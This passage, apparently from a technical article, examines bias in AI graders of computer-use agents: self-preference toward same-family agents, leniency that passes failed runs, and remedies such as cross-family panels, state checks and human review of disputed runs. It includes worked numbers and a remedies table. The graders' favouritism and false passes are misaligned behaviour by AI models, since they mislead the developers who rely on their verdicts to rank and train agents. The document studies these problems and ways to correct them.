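Much of the change is a shift from leniency to strictness. For the larger model on the full set, the mean of the two error rates fell only from about 17% to 14%. The smaller model improved more, from 21% to 14%. According to Sun and colleagues, the reinforcement learning stage mostly changed which errors the model made, not how many. On benchmarks outside their training data, the graders also caught more failures than ordinary Qwen models.

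Grading all 1,019 OSReward runs costs about $1.36 with the 9B model, compared with $45 for GPT-5.5. The 51,200 verdicts needed for a modest training run would cost about $68 instead of $2,300.

OS-Shepherd is related to Qwen, its base model, and to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced most of the reasoning it learned to imitate. The published results don't show whether it favours agents from either family. The filter for unanimous verdicts removes runs on which the VLMs disagreed, but a failed run that they all judged successful enters the training set with the wrong label.

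### Using programs and people where they help most

A state check addresses every cause of favouritism because no model judges the result. It can cover just part of a task. In the calendar example, a program can check the stored date while a grader decides whether the appointment's description is adequate.

Models can write such programs. To produce training tasks for Ubuntu, Sun and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write each task and a way to verify it. A second model reviewed the results, and the researchers tested that the programs ran. Where no file recorded the outcome, the task included instructions for a VLM on what to inspect. Having a model write the checks saves labour but can bring back a shared origin. If Gemini writes a check for an ambiguous request, it may build in the same interpretation that a Gemini agent will later follow. A person or an unrelated model should therefore compare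 the check with the request.

Human review is most useful where graders disagree. The two graders in the panel example are each wrong on 12% of runs and disagree on about 14%. If people settle those disagreements correctly, the only errors left are the 4.8% of runs that both graders get wrong. For 1,000 runs, people would have to label about 144, which would take about 113 hours at the 47 minutes per run that OSReward's labelling took.

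One of the two graders should be unrelated to the agent, so that favouritism by the other grader produces disagreement. People should also check a random sample of the runs that both graders passed, because the graders don't disagree when they make the same error. The same review rules must apply to every agent in a comparison. If people reviewed disputed passes only for the related agent, they would correct that agent's wrong passes but not its competitors'.

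Pombal and colleagues found that criteria on which judges often disagreed were more prone to self-preference, so disagreement can also identify bad criteria. Deleting these criteria would lower the measured bias but also change what the test covers. Rewriting unclear criteria, or having people judge them, keeps them in the test.

### When a stronger relative is the better grader

Suppose a developer is choosing between Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o to grade an agent built on Claude. On OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 11% of failures and GPT-4o passed 31%. Even if favouritism raised Claude's rate for this agent to 16%, it would pass only about half as many failures as GPT-4o. Claude would therefore be the better grader for selecting training runs or estimating this agent's success rate, despite being related to the agent.

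For ranking agents, a Claude grader might be a worse choice than GPT-4o even if it judges individual outputs more accurately. Suppose the Claude agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and an unrelated competitor on 62%. The Claude grader passes 91% of both agents' successes, 16% of the Claude agent's failures and 11% of the competitor's. GPT-4o passes 97% of successes and 31% of failures for both. The Claude grader would then give the Claude agent a pass rate of 61.0% and the competitor 60.6%, which reverses their true order. GPT-4o would give them 70.6% and 71.9%, which preserves it.

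| | Claude agent | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Reported by the Claude grader | 61.0% | 60.6% |
| Reported by GPT-4o | 70.6% | 71.9% |

The Claude grader's estimates are much closer to the true rates, but it ranks the wrong agent first. GPT-4o ranks the agents correctly because it is equally lenient to both in this example, which may not be true of a real unrelated grader.

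The way to decide is to run both graders on the same human-labelled runs from both agents. For a ranking, the important figure is each grader's error in the gap between the agents:

error = (related agent's lead according to the grader) − (related agent's lead according to people)

In the example it is 2.4 points for the Claude grader and 0.7 for GPT-4o. To select training runs, the developer should instead compare the two graders' false pass rates on the related agent's runs and how many good runs each would reject. Overall accuracy isn't enough to answer either question, as GPT-5's leniency towards its own programs showed. A less accurate judge could still be better for those programs if it passed fewer of the failing ones.

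A developer can also use both graders and accept a run only if both pass it. At the rates above, and if their errors were independent, the pair would pass about 5% of the Claude agent's failures and 88% of its successes. The 5% is optimistic, because GPT-4o passed 83% of the failures on the Hard subset and would seldom reject a convincing one.

### Remedies, causes and costs

The table separates evidence about favouritism from evidence about general leniency.

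| Remedy | What it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader from another family | Recognition, familiarity and inherited habits; some shared errors | Favouritism: own-family judges of text gave 6.7 points more support. Leniency: still common across families | Possibly a weaker grader |
| Panel of several families | One family's preference | Favouritism: lower but still present on text. Accuracy on agents: about one point better | Several times as many calls |
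| UDA | Preferences that differ between judges | Favouritism: much smaller extremes on pairs of text answers | Several judges and a trained correction |
| Hiding or rewording reasoning | Style | Favouritism: rewording halved preference leakage on text. Leniency: persists without the agent's commentary | 1.8 points of accuracy for hiding it; an extra call for rewording |
| Self-Grounded Verification | Justifying a plausible run | Leniency: up to 25 points more failures caught | One extra call and some lost successes |
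| Rubric learned from labelled runs | The grader's known mistakes | Leniency: 6 wrong passes instead of 9, possibly by chance | 111 labelled runs and about 200 grading calls |
| Comparing one quality at a time | Reliance on a general impression | Favouritism: 31.5% lower on pairs of text answers | A longer prompt or more calls |
| Visual evidence for each criterion | Reliance on the agent's account | Leniency: low in the Universal Verifier, but the separate effect is unknown | Many more calls on long runs |
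| OS-Shepherd | False successes | Leniency: false pass rate down from 40% to 14% for the 9B model | More good runs failed; ties to Qwen and Gemini |
| State check | All causes, if the check is correct | No model verdict on the part it covers | A program for each task |
| People for disputed runs | Errors that only one grader makes | Errors fall from 12% to about 5% in the worked example | About 47 minutes per disputed run |
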